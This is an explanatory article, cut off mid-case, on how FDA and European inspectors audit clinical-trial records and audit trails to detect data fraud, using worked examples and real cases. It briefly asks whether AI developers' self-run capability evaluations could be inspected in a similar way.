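# Good clinical practice inspections, data fraud by trial sponsors, and whether AI developers could be inspected the same way

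## What regulators check when they inspect a clinical trial

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must show a regulator the results of clinical trials, which test the medicine in people. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union the European Medicines Agency evaluates the applications, and the member states' own authorities supply the inspectors. Regulators do not run the trials, and the numbers in an application come from hospitals, laboratories and company databases that the reviewers have never seen. Inspectors therefore visit the places where the work happened, read the original records, compare them with what the company submitted and grade their findings.

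The FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) states that the agency inspects research to judge the quality and integrity of the data it receives and to protect the people and animals in the studies. Inspectors can check whether a trial's records for a given day agree with each other and look as if somebody made them that day. They do not repeat the experiment, and they have no independent way of knowing what a patient's blood pressure was on a particular day three years ago.

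### One blood-pressure reading, from chart to application

Suppose a company is testing a drug for high blood pressure. Eight weeks into treatment, a nurse at one hospital measures a patient's blood pressure at 152 over 94 and writes it in the chart with the time and a signature. That entry is the source record, the first record of the observation. At another hospital, the source record might be a file stored in an automatic blood pressure cuff.

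Someone at the hospital then types the reading into an electronic form, under a code number instead of the patient's name. The form feeds the company's trial database, where data managers look for gaps and implausible values and send questions back to the hospital. Once the hospital has answered, the company locks the database, its statisticians learn which patients took which drug, and they compute the averages. The reading is now a tiny part of a result such as "pressure fell by four points more than on the older drug". That result goes into the trial report, which goes into the marketing application, the company's request for permission to sell the drug.

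The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes the timetable from there in *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Within 45 days of receiving an application for a brand-name drug, FDA staff aim to meet to plan the review, including which sites to inspect. They aim to finish the whole review within ten months of filing. Most inspectors therefore arrive after patients have finished the trial, when little is left to examine except the records.

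The reading can go wrong at every stage. If a patient misses a visit, a staff member can invent a plausible figure, and a dishonest doctor can invent the patient too. Staff can also change a reading to get someone into the trial. If the rules admit only people whose upper reading is at least 140 and the cuff shows 137, they can write 141 in the chart. Whoever types the reading into the form can enter 142 instead of 152, by mistake or on purpose, and anyone with editing rights in the database can alter it later. Finally, a statistician who already knows who took which drug can find reasons to leave out the patients who did badly. Even small changes can distort the result. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, taking ten points off the readings of 20 patients in one group lowers that group's average by two points, half of the four-point advantage in the example.

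Comparing records catches some of these falsehoods much more easily than others. If the chart shows 152 and the database shows 142, an inspector who compares them will notice within a minute. If the chart itself is false, it will match the database, and the inspector needs another record that the forger forgot to falsify, such as the appointment book or the pharmacy's tablet count. Inspectors can detect missing patients only if they have a list of everyone who entered the trial.

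A case similar to the altered reading occurred in Japan. In 2007 *The Lancet* published the Jikei Heart Study, a trial of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug made by the Swiss company Novartis. The trial came from the Jikei University School of Medicine in Tokyo, which announced in July 2013 that it would retract the paper. Its investigation had found that the blood-pressure data differed from the patients' medical records, according to CardioExchange's *More Bad News for Valsartan* (2013). The comparison did not show who had changed the data. Novartis employees had worked on the trial, but the paper did not disclose their connection to the company. Novartis said an independent investigation had found no evidence that its employee manipulated the data, and the employee denied doing so. A university official said the university's own inquiry had not ruled it out.

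The paper was one of several Japanese university studies alleged to contain bogus data that exaggerated the drug's power to prevent strokes and angina, according to Medical Xpress' *Japan university reveals more claims of fabricated drug data* (2013). These studies had played no part in the decision to allow valsartan to be sold. Japan's national health insurance had approved the drug in November 2000, and yearly sales there peaked at ¥140 billion in 2012, according to *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Authors Involved in the Valsartan Scandal*. A blogger raised the first alarm in late 2011 by pointing out apparent errors in papers by the chief investigator of a sister trial in Kyoto.

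### Who signs what, and who keeps it

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the version of the international standard in force in Europe, divides the work of a clinical trial among a few parties.

The sponsor is the company or organization that starts and manages the trial and arranges its funding. In the United States, a sponsor must normally file an investigational application before testing a new drug in people, and a marketing application afterwards. A sponsor can skip the first application for trials run entirely abroad, as GAO explains, but the FDA will consider the results only if the trials met its good-practice requirements. The sponsor keeps the contracts, the records of drug shipments and the statistical programs behind the reported results.

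A clinical investigator is the doctor or researcher who runs the trial at one site. In the United States investigators in drug trials sign a statement, Form FDA 1572, in which they commit themselves to follow the trial's written plan, the protocol. They keep the charts, the signed consent forms and a count of every dose that came in, went to a patient or went back. Control of these site records is supposed to stay with the investigator, which matters for the blood-pressure reading: a sponsor that wanted to change it in the database would still face a chart it does not hold. Investigators are also the people whom inspectors visit most, accounting for 609 of the 1,076 research inspections in the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. (The FDA, confusingly, calls its own inspectors "investigators" as well.)

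Many sponsors hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run all or part of a trial. The current guideline includes CROs under the wider term "service provider". The sponsor keeps final responsibility for any work it hands over, and any task that the written agreement does not transfer stays with the sponsor.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, must approve the protocol before the first patient joins. The guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one who is independent of the hospital. The committee keeps its minutes and membership lists for regulators to inspect. It reviews the trial's plan and continuing safety, but it isn't expected to detect false readings.

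Sponsors send monitors to the sites during a trial, and auditors to check how the whole trial is managed. Regulators also send inspectors, who have legal powers. US law requires the parties to a trial to give the FDA all relevant paper and electronic records and access to the computer systems that hold or process them, and it lets the agency copy the records. The FDA must inspect at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner, and the usual protections for trade secrets apply.

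Much of this access is arranged long before an inspection. Sponsors' agreements with hospitals and contractors are meant to allow inspection by domestic and foreign authorities, and consent forms tell patients that regulators may read their medical records.

### Three standards, and the test of a good record

Good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials in people. Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers safety studies done before or alongside those trials, mostly in animals. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers how the drug is made. The FDA's GLP rules are in part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its GMP rules are in parts 210 and 211. Its rules for human trials are spread over several parts, including 50 on consent, 56 on ethics committees and 312 on investigational drugs.

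The boundaries matter because the famous scandals fall on different sides of them. Industrial Bio-Test, the laboratory whose fraud helped bring about modern inspection, falsified animal studies. The case of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, was largely about factories and tests of how long the products kept. A sponsor can have accurate hospital charts and a badly run factory, and an inspector checking the charts would not necessarily discover the factory's problems. The standards overlap at one point, since the drug that patients take in a trial must itself come from a plant that follows GMP.

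A company that wants to sell a generic copy of an existing drug usually does not repeat the large trials. Instead, it runs a bioequivalence study, which tests whether the copy reaches the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the brand-name product. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug in a series of blood samples from each person. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages must usually lie between 80 and 125 per cent, for both peak concentration and total exposure over time. The FDA has separate inspection programmes for the clinic that doses the volunteers and the laboratory that analyses the blood. Approval of the generic can depend on a few hundred measurements from one laboratory, so false data there do more damage than false data from one hospital in a trial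 with a hundred. GAO also found that the US regulations for these studies lacked some basic requirements, such as keeping records and following the protocol, which limited the FDA's ability to cite serious failings. The agency had begun to revise the regulations.

Inspectors judge the records in any study by five criteria, known as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The current guideline applies all five to source records and adds "complete". For a blood pressure reading of 152 over 94, attributable means that the chart identifies the nurse who took it. Legible means that a stranger can read it years later, and contemporaneous means that the nurse wrote it down at the time, rather than filling in a month of visits the evening before an inspection. Original means that the inspector sees the first entry or a verified copy. Accurate means that the cuff showed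 those numbers. An inspector can judge the first four largely from the record and the log of changes to it, but a careful forger can produce a false entry that meets all four. Accuracy is harder to check because it depends on what happened when only the nurse and the patient were in the room.

The current GCP standard is E6(R3), the third revision of a 1996 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH's founding members were the American, European and Japanese drug regulators and the drug industry's associations from those regions. The principles and Annex 1, which covers ordinary trials, took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Annex 2 follows on 15 January 2027 and covers newer designs, such as trials that patients join from home or that use existing health records.

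The FDA announced its final version of the principles and Annex 1 in the Federal Register (2025) on 9 September 2025. That version has no separate effective date because in the United States it is guidance, which binds neither the agency nor the companies. The enforceable duties are in the regulations. By then, the FDA had released Annex 2 only as a draft, *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2024), in December 2024.

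### How inspection began

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, more than a third of all the tests in the country's private laboratories. Wild rats got into the animal rooms and gnawed at the caged ones. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant later testified that the head of toxicology had made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals.

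In 1976 the FDA found inconsistent data in a study by the laboratory Bio-Test and began to check the laboratory's other studies. It soon opened proceedings to withdraw approval of the painkiller naproxen, whose file included a long Bio-Test study in rats. In 1978 it concluded that Monsanto, Bio-Test's largest customer, had known of significant problems with two studies before submitting them to the government. A federal court convicted three men of fraud in 1983. One of them had moved from Monsanto to Bio-Test and back.

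The scandal was only one cause of the reforms that followed. The FDA's *HFP Bioresearch Monitoring Program* recounts that FDA field staff surveyed the conduct of studies between 1972 and 1974, and that Congress reviewed their findings and ordered an agency-wide programme. A task force set up that programme, Bioresearch Monitoring or BIMO, in 1977, and the FDA published its GLP rules in December 1978. Before BIMO, the government had largely relied on companies and the laboratories they paid to report their results honestly. BIMO now covers animal laboratories, trial sites, sponsors, CROs and ethics committees.

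Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often run dangerous capability evaluations before releasing a model. These test whether the model could, for example, break into computer networks unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. Outside bodies test some models, but the developer mostly chooses, runs and scores the evaluations and publishes the results itself. It therefore does the work that a drug trial divides between sponsor, investigator and laboratory, and no separate institution holds its own copy of the original records, as a hospital does in a drug trial.

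Whether inspecting AI developers would help depends partly on how well inspection has worked for medicines. The evidence on medicines consists of inspectors' rules and manuals, fraud cases, statistical re-analyses of suspect data, counts of inspections and their findings, and comparisons of announced and surprise visits. For AI, there are legal proposals, a few outside examinations of developers, and the logs that developers' computers already keep. The two questions for all of this evidence are whether inspection finds false records and whether it deters people from making them. Fraud cases mainly help answer the first. The second is harder to answer because inspectors cannot count forgeries that people decided not to make.

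## How an inspection is carried out

The FDA publishes its manuals for inspectors, which it calls compliance programmes. Each covers one kind of inspection. Programme 7348.811 covers clinical investigators, and its December 2008 edition (FDA, 2008) runs from the first contact with the site to the choice of sanction. Programme 7348.810, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (FDA, 2021), covers companies. The manuals list the records to pull and the faults to look for, so they are good evidence of what the agency wants inspectors to catch. An inspection is usually a visit to a hospital or clinic while the FDA is reviewing a marketing application.

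### Which sites get a visit

The FDA can approve a drug without inspecting any of the trial's sites. Its Office of Scientific Investigations orders these inspections for the agency's drug centre. According to Cara Alfaro, who works in the office, it usually orders them when the active ingredient is new, or when a company wants to add a dose, a patient group or a use to an existing drug (*FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs*, 2024). It may also order them if the trial departed from its protocol in major ways, or if people learned who was taking which drug when they weren't supposed to.

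The office picks the sites together with the reviewers and statisticians. Software called the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool calculates a risk score for each site from its enrolment, its results, complaints against it, its serious adverse events, its protocol deviations and the time since its last inspection. Staff then consider factors the score leaves out, such as how much one site changes the overall result. They choose two or three sites per protocol on average, so about 97 sites in a hundred-site trial get no visit. This approach mainly guards against false data at the sites that matter most to the result, and is less likely to catch it at a small site. The score draws partly on data from the sponsor, and a site whose staff invent healthy, punctual patients may report few adverse events and deviations.

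The office sends an assignment to the FDA's field inspectors, who work in a separate office. FDA's *Part II*, an older web copy of the investigator manual's chapter on assignments, lists what an assignment should contain: the site, the purpose, any specific concerns, the protocol, tables of data and, where appropriate, a sampling plan. A sampling plan sets the minimum number of patients' records the inspector should read to have a high probability of finding any problem. The tables come from the sponsor, which submits listings of each patient's data by site, so the inspector arrives with the sponsor's version of the data.

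### The first day

Inspectors usually announce the visit a few days ahead, although the FDA can decide not to. On arrival they show their credentials and give the person in charge a Form FDA 482, the notice of inspection. Outside the United States they show their credentials but do not issue the form, according to the FDA's December 2025 guidance.

Inspectors next hold an interview and tour the site. According to *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections* (Coquia, 2023), they ask how the sponsor selected the doctor, how the site recruited its patients, what went wrong during the trial and which other studies the doctor has run. They look at the examination rooms, the laboratory space and the place where the trial drug is kept. This is partly a check on the paperwork. For example, if the site ran its own laboratory tests, the manual tells inspectors to find out whether it has the equipment for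 each one, since missing equipment could cast doubt on the results. Inspectors also ask for a list of the tasks that the doctor delegated, and can ask for the licence of anyone whose qualifications look doubtful.

### Comparing the records

The core of the visit is source data verification, which Coquia defines as comparing the original data from the site with the data submitted to the FDA. Inspectors concentrate on the measurements used to judge whether the drug worked, on adverse events and on departures from the protocol. Both manuals tell them to leave it to the reviewers to assess the trial's design and interpret its results.

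Inspectors can usually compare a figure across the chart, the case report form (on which the site sends its data to the sponsor) and the listing in the application. A mismatch helps to show where the figure changed. If the chart and the form both show 152 and the listing shows 142, the figure changed after it left the site, and the inspector has reason to look at the sponsor or its contractors. If the chart shows 152 and the form shows 142, somebody at the site probably changed or mistyped it. In a for-cause inspection of a trial still under way, there may be no submitted listing, so inspectors can compare only the chart and the form.

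Suppose an inspector visits a site in the blood-pressure trial that lists 40 patients, and plans to read ten of their charts. If four charts contain invented visits and the inspector picks at random, the chance of missing all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent. Reading 20 charts cuts that to about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the inspector will recognise a false chart on reading it, which is harder than selecting one.

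Patient 7's chart shows a reading of 152 in week eight, but the listing shows 142. One mismatch suggests a typing error. The inspector looks for a correction on the form and asks who made it, why, and whether the doctor knew. A pattern of mismatches is more worrying. If typing errors are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, ten of them will all go in the same direction only about once in 500 times. If the mismatched values in the listing cluster just above the 140 needed to enter the trial, that would suggest staff were letting in patients who didn't qualify.

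The listing shows eight visits for patient 19, but there is no chart. The hospital may have lost it or sent it to an archive, or the patient may never have existed. Under the manual, inspectors should check for adequate evidence that every patient was alive and available throughout the trial, using appointment books, sign-in logs and screening lists. A blood result from an outside laboratory would also help, because the site would have had to send a blood sample from someone. Even if patient 19 existed, the missing chart is a violation, because nobody can verify the eight readings.

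Suppose Patient 31's chart and listing both record a visit on a Sunday when the clinic was closed. Comparing the two records would not reveal the problem, so the inspector has to notice the date. The nurse may have written the wrong day, in which case the laboratory may have received a blood sample on the Monday. If five patients have visits recorded on that same Sunday and the laboratory received nothing from any of them, it is more likely that someone later recorded visits that never happened.

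Alfaro describes a real case of this kind. In a late-stage trial, a doctor was supposed to score ten aspects of each patient's condition from 0 to 6 on an electronic device before a three-hour infusion of the drug. Two infusions began at 9.30 and 9.40 a.m., but the device's clock showed that the doctor began entering those patients' scores at 12.45 and 12.52 p.m., after the infusions had ended. The doctor said the examinations had taken place on time and the scores came from memory. The device hadn't failed, and there were no paper notes. For some patients, the doctor had also logged in under a colleague's name. Inspectors could establish that the records were late and wrongly attributed, but not whether the scores were true.

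### Tablets and signatures

Inspectors also count the drug. The manual tells them to compare the amount shipped to the site with the amounts received, used, and returned or destroyed. If each of the 40 patients takes one tablet a day for twelve weeks, they need 84 tablets each and 3,360 in all. A site that received 4,000 should have about 640 left, plus any that patients forgot to take. If seven of the patients were made up, there should be another 588 tablets left over unless somebody disposed of them. The count is useful because the site doesn't control the sponsor's shipping records, but it is less likely to catch a forger who gets rid of the extra tablets.

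To protect patients, inspectors check that each person signed a consent form before any trial procedure, and that the ethics committee had approved that version of the form. They read every form at a site with 25 patients or fewer. At a larger site they may read a sample and expand it if they find a problem. The forms can also help inspectors detect fraud, since a signature is evidence that a person existed. The manual's examples of falsified data include signatures that don't match, consent forms for patients who did not take part, results of procedures that nobody performed, and one person's blood sample labelled as another's. An inspector who suspects a crime reports it to a supervisor, who may refer it to the FDA's criminal investigators.

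### Inspecting the sponsor

An inspection of a sponsor or CRO focuses more on oversight. Under 7348.810, inspectors collect the organisation charts and find out who could approve the study reports and datasets. They check that staff who were supposed to be blinded did no work that would reveal which treatments participants received. They read the contracts that transferred duties to a CRO and check that the sponsor told the FDA about the transfer.

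Inspectors then test whether the sponsor's monitoring worked. If a doctor reported serious adverse events too late and the sponsor never noticed, inspectors copy the monitoring plan, the reports of the monitors' visits and the late reports. The sponsor is answerable for missing a problem at a site as well as for causing one. For drugs, the FDA can take the same action against a CRO as against a sponsor for any duty the CRO accepted in writing. The device rules have no provision for transferring duties, so the sponsor answers for its contractor's failures.

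### From Form 483 to a grade

At the closing meeting, inspectors go through their findings and hand over a Form FDA 483 if they saw departures from the regulations. Under the investigator manual, a departure from guidance alone does not belong on the form. The current GCP guideline is only guidance in the United States, so a departure from it should be listed only if it also breaks a regulation. Anantha (2024), in *Clinical Investigator Inspection Readiness*, stresses that the entries are possible violations. The FDA centre that ordered the inspection decides later whether each one is a violation and how much it matters.

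The site does not have to reply, but if it does so within 15 business days, the FDA will generally consider the reply before it acts. The agency recommends that the site respond to each observation separately, saying whether it agrees, what it has corrected, what it will correct and by when. Meanwhile, the inspector writes a full report with copies of the evidence and proposes a grade. The centre sets the final grade, which the FDA publishes.

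No action indicated (NAI) means that the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action. Voluntary action indicated (VAI) means that the inspector found a small number of violations that did not seriously affect patients' safety or the data. Official action indicated (OAI), under the 2008 manual, requires violations that are repeated or deliberate, or that involve giving false information to the FDA or the sponsor. The violations must also be serious or numerous enough to have put patients at unreasonable risk, compromised their rights or made the data unreliable. A violation is repeated if it happened more than once. Deliberate violations include those committed in reckless disregard of an obvious risk, even by someone who did not know the law.

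OAI is rare, at 15 of the 609 investigator inspections in the FDA's fiscal 2024 figures, and it does not necessarily mean fraud. Anantha gives two examples in which nobody had invented anything. At one site, young patients received about ten times the maximum daily dose. At the other, a rater who scored patients' depression had access to safety measurements that could have revealed who was on the drug. Alfaro's case of the late scores ended as VAI, even though it cast direct doubt on the trial's main measurement. The grade evidently depends on judgement about intent, scale and harm, and a VAI does not guarantee that the data were sound.

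### What happens to the application, and to the people

The Office of Scientific Investigations passes serious findings to the reviewers as they emerge, without waiting for the grade. It can also add more sites, inspect the sponsor or CRO, or send the sponsor questions. In the case of the late scores, it recommended a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions, for instance without the doubtful data, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

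The FDA can also reject a site's data outright. The blood-pressure trial has 100 patients in each group. Suppose the 40 patients at the inspected site are split equally between the groups. If the drug's advantage is twelve points at that site and two points everywhere else, the average is the four points in the application. Without the site, the advantage falls to two points. A company can therefore lose half of its drug's measured advantage because of misconduct at a hospital it doesn't own, which gives it a reason to watch its sites closely.

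Other sanctions apply to individuals. The FDA sends a warning letter when the doctor can correct the problems and a written plan has a good chance of preventing new ones. For repeated or deliberate violations or false reports, the agency can begin disqualification. The doctor first gets an opportunity to explain, and if disqualified may no longer run trials of products that the FDA regulates. Debarment, which usually follows a federal felony conviction related to drug trials, goes further and bars the person from working for a drug company in any capacity.

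If a trial is still running, the FDA can stop it with a clinical hold. It can also seek civil penalties, an injunction or prosecution, and under the Application Integrity Policy it can stop reviewing a company's applications.

### The power to look

These steps depend on a right of access, which Congress spelled out in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 (FDORA). The FDA already had a general power to inspect establishments, and its regulations already required investigators to open their records. The new provision names the places research inspectors may enter, including those a sponsor uses to develop an application, and the information they may see, including the conduct, results and analyses of studies. The FDA says the change clarifies its authority.

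FDORA also ordered the FDA to explain its inspection practices, which it did in guidance issued in December 2025. The guidance replaced two information sheets from 2006 and 2010, and much of it collects material already in the manuals. Sites with electronic records should be ready to give inspectors access when they arrive, and a site's failure to acknowledge the announcement should not delay the visit. When time permits, inspectors should discuss problems with management as they find them, or daily. The FDA generally follows the same practices abroad as in the United States, except for the notice form and the timing of announcements.

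If a doctor refuses entry, the inspector explains the law. If the doctor still refuses, under the 2008 manual, the inspector hands over the Form 482, leaves and reports the refusal, and the agency can seek a warrant. If the doctor lets the inspector in but withholds some records, the inspector continues the inspection and reports the refusal in the same way. Long delays can count as refusal. The manual lists refusing an inspection as an example of a serious violation, so it can lead to an OAI grade and disqualification.

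An American court warrant is of little use at a foreign clinic, so the FDA relies on the company's wish to have its trial data accepted. For foreign trials run without an American investigational application, one condition of acceptance is that the agency can validate the data through an on-site inspection if it considers one necessary. If a site refuses, the FDA may reject the study's data.

### Inspecting from a distance

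When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most travel, the FDA began to examine research sites remotely, by video call and by reading records that the sites sent. It completed 140 of these remote regulatory assessments in fiscal 2021, including 35 of clinical investigators' sites. By fiscal 2024 it was doing none of investigators' sites and used the method mainly for bioequivalence laboratories (48 assessments) and ethics committees (17).

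The FDA states that remote assessments are "not equivalent to an on-site inspection", although since 2025 it has given them similar grades. One difference is legal, since an inspection generally means that officials physically enter the premises. Another is practical. In the worked example, a video call could show an inspector the chart for patient 19, but the site's staff would hold the camera and choose the file, and the inspector couldn't walk into the pharmacy or ask the receptionist for the appointment book. This matters less for laboratory data, because much of the evidence is already in instrument files. The agency describes remote assessments as voluntary in its 2024 figures, but it also has a statutory power to request records before an inspection or instead of one.

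### The European route

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee can request an inspection while it considers an application. The agency coordinates the inspection, and national inspectors carry it out in much the same way as the FDA's. They report to the committee, which weighs their findings when it recommends for or against approval.

European inspectors grade each finding separately. A critical finding adversely affects patients' rights, safety or well-being, or the quality and integrity of the data. A major finding might do so, and a minor one would not be expected to. Several major findings can add up to a critical one, and a critical finding can lead to rejection of the data. The American system gives the whole visit one grade, which is easier to count and publish, but separate grades make it easier to see which fault caused the problem. In Europe,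 for example, a forged chart and an unsigned training log would each get their own grade. The FDA and its foreign counterparts share information and sometimes inspect together.

### What the manuals leave to the inspector

The FDA calls the outlines in both manuals a minimum and tells inspectors to expand the work as circumstances require. Under the 2008 manual, inspectors compare source records with the submitted data, but how many of the 40 charts an inspector reads, and how closely, depends on the assignment, the time available and the inspector. In Alfaro's case, the problem came to light because the infusion times did not fit the times on the rating device, though each record looked ordinary by itself. A manual can include instructions to check that the site followed the protocol, but it can't list every pair of records worth comparing, and it doesn't show how often a busy inspector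 would think to compare them.

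## Audit trails and electronic trial records

The late scores were discovered because the rating device had recorded when the doctor entered them. Many trial systems keep a log of this kind, called an audit trail. *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), which a working group of European inspectors adopted for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), defines it as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets a reader reconstruct how an electronic record was created, changed or deleted. Each line should show the field, the old and new values, the user's name, role and organisation, the date and time and, where applicable, the reason for the change. The log preserves old values that the database would otherwise overwrite, just as a careful nurse correcting a paper record strikes out a wrong figure so that it stays readable.

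FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), a set of questions and answers for the industry, calls for the log to record deliberate actions, such as saving or submitting a form, and any edit to a completed field, but not every keystroke. If the system queries an implausible figure and the nurse corrects it, the log should keep the original figure, the query and the correction. Under the European guideline, users should not be able to change the date or time on the device they use to enter data. The FDA would allow only system administrators to change it, and would have each change recorded.

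### Reading one patient's log

Suppose a company is testing a drug for depression. At weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12, a trained rater interviews each patient for 20 minutes and enters a score from 0 to 60, with higher scores meaning worse depression. The company locks the database on 17 June, and on 24 June its statisticians learn which patients, including Patient 12, took the drug. The hypothetical log for Patient 12's score has eight lines.

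| Line | Date and time (UTC) | Account | Item | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March, 09:14:22 | n.lee | Week 0 score | (empty) | 36 | First entry |
| 2 | 4 March, 09:20:47 | n.lee | Week 0 score | 36 | 34 | Added up wrongly |
| 3 | 27 May, 18:02:10 | d.hall | Week 4 score | (empty) | 31 | First entry |
| 4 | 27 May, 18:02:16 | d.hall | Week 8 score | (empty) | 29 | First entry |
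| 5 | 27 May, 18:02:21 | d.hall | Week 12 score | (empty) | 27 | First entry |
| 6 | 10 June, 11:40:03 | admin1 | Audit trail | On | Off | Maintenance |
| 7 | 10 June, 14:15:30 | admin1 | Audit trail | Off | On | Maintenance finished |
| 8 | 26 June, 16:37:51 | admin1 | Week 12 score | 24 | 19 | Data correction |

Lines 1 and 2 look like ordinary work. The same person corrected the score within seven minutes and gave a reason that an inspector can check by adding up the items.

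In lines 3 to 5, Dr Hall's account entered the scores from three visits, spread over eight weeks, in 11 seconds. Dr Hall may have copied them from paper forms, so the inspector asks to see the forms. If the protocol told raters to type scores straight into the system, there should be no forms, and the entries for weeks 4 and 8 are weeks late at best. The rest of the log helps to show whether the scores are genuine. Suppose the same account entered 45 scores for 15 patients in four minutes that evening. Those scores represent 15 hours of interviews, and the hospital's appointment book should show when they took place.

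The gap is between lines 6 and 7, when an administrator switched the log off for more than two and a half hours. Line 5 left the week 12 score at 27, but line 8 starts from 24, so somebody changed the score in between without the change being logged. The obvious suspicion is that this happened while the log was off, although a person with access to the underlying database can sometimes change a value there without the application recording it. A backup from before 10 June would at least confirm the 27. An inspector can find this fault without a special tool by checking that each old value matches the new value before it.

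Line 8 is the worst because the change came two days after unblinding and made a patient on the drug look better. Together with the earlier unexplained change, it raised the patient's improvement from 7 points to 15. The European Medicines Agency's text of E6(R3), the current good clinical practice guideline, allows changes to data after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances. The investigator should authorise any such change, and both the audit trail and the trial report should include it. The inspector therefore looks for Dr Hall's authorisation and for an original record with a score of 19.

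Editing the depression score from an administrator's account is a problem even if 19 turns out to be right. Administrators can alter settings, user accounts and sometimes the log itself, so the European inspectors want them to have no part in running the trial or in producing, changing or reviewing its data.

The inspector exports every patient's log to check whether the edits favoured the drug across the trial. Suppose the logs show 12 changes after unblinding, and all 12 helped the drug, either by lowering the score of a patient who took it or by raising the score of one who took the placebo. As with the one-sided typing errors in the blood-pressure trial, chance is a poor explanation, because 12 honest corrections would all favour the drug only about once in 4,000 times. Under the European guideline, sponsors should review the logs this way themselves while the trial is running, for example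 by looking for entries at odd hours, unauthorised access and signs of manipulation.

### What the rules require

In the United States the binding rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA published in March 1997. Its current text, in eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), covers records that other FDA regulations require, when they are kept electronically. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the parts on audit trails and validation, and an answer in its 2024 question-and-answer guidance keeps that policy. The same answer states that audit trails must capture every change, yet it lets a company decide, based on a documented risk assessment, whether to use an audit trail or another safeguard. The FDA can still act if the underlying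 record is missing or false.

The 2024 answers, the European guideline and E6(R3) are all guidance, but EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) describes validated systems and an audit trail as requirements of E6(R3).

All these texts protect metadata, the information that gives a value its meaning, such as its unit, its author and the time of entry. An inspector can't use a score of 19 without knowing whose it is or what it replaced. The European guideline warns that losing metadata can make data unusable. Part 11 requires that changes do not obscure earlier entries. The FDA's 2024 answers say that companies should preserve the metadata with the records and be ready to hand over both. E6(R3)'s new chapter on data governance asks the responsible party to work out which metadata each system holds and which need review and retention. It also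 asks that nobody disable the audit trail. People may modify the trail only in rare cases, for example to remove a patient's name entered by accident, and they must log what they did and why.

Part 11 limits system access to authorised individuals and requires each person's combination of user code and password to be unique. The FDA and the European inspectors both reject shared logins, which the European inspectors call a violation of data integrity. E6(R3) calls for logs of new accounts and changed permissions, and for companies to withdraw permissions that people no longer need. Under the European guideline, a system that lets an administrator switch off the audit trail should automatically record when this happens, as in line 6.

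Validation means testing, and documenting, that a system does what its users need. Part 11 requires it, including a test that the system can reveal altered records. The later texts allow the effort to vary with the risk, so software that calculates doses deserves more testing than software that books appointments. Outside vendors supply much of this software, and the sponsor may rely on their tests after examining them. European inspectors expect to see the record of that examination, even if it is in an audit report, whereas the FDA generally does not ask for audit reports.

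The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes. The FDA prefers a searchable, sortable format but accepts static files such as PDFs where that isn't practical. European inspectors do not accept static copies of data that users could originally sort and query, and they want the sponsor to be able to restore a database after shutting it down. The format matters to someone reading Patient 12's log because finding every entry by one account takes seconds in a spreadsheet but could take days in a thousand pages of PDF.

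The widest gap concerns who holds the data. E6(R3) states that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of data in the systems that collect them, to prevent undetectable changes. Under the European guideline, this condition is not met if the data sit on a server that only the sponsor controls, or that belongs to a contractor who is not independent of the sponsor. It is also not met if the hospital gets its copy from the sponsor, since the sponsor could alter the copy first. Each investigator should be able to download a contemporaneous certified copy. The guideline also allows technical alternatives, such as a tamper-proof ledger that independent parties hold.

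Inspectors still have to remind investigators to keep control of their patients' data. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* explains that this control must include the metadata and continue after the database is shut down.

Part 11 has no equivalent rule. Its ordinary controls are for "closed" systems, in which the people responsible for the records also control access to them. A database that the sponsor runs alone would qualify, as would a server on which an AI developer keeps the only logs of its own tests. The FDA's 2024 answers focus on the opposite risk, that the sponsor will lose access to data that a contractor holds.

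### The deleted records at Applied Therapeutics

That danger became real in 2024, when Applied Therapeutics, a New York company, was seeking approval for govorestat, a drug for the rare inherited disease classic galactosemia. Its trial involved 47 children, according to Fierce Biotech's *Applied Therapeutics' trial conduct scrutinized in FDA warning letter*. The trial used Q-global, a web-based system from the publisher Pearson, for some of the tests that measured whether the drug worked.

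FDA's *Warning Letter Applied Therapeutics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 696833* (27 November 2024) reports that a contractor working for Applied deleted electronic data from Q-global on 27 March 2024, two days after the FDA announced an inspection at one of the hospitals. The contractor deleted the data and audit trails for all 47 children, across every site, so inspectors could not check the records when they visited the company from 29 April to 3 May.

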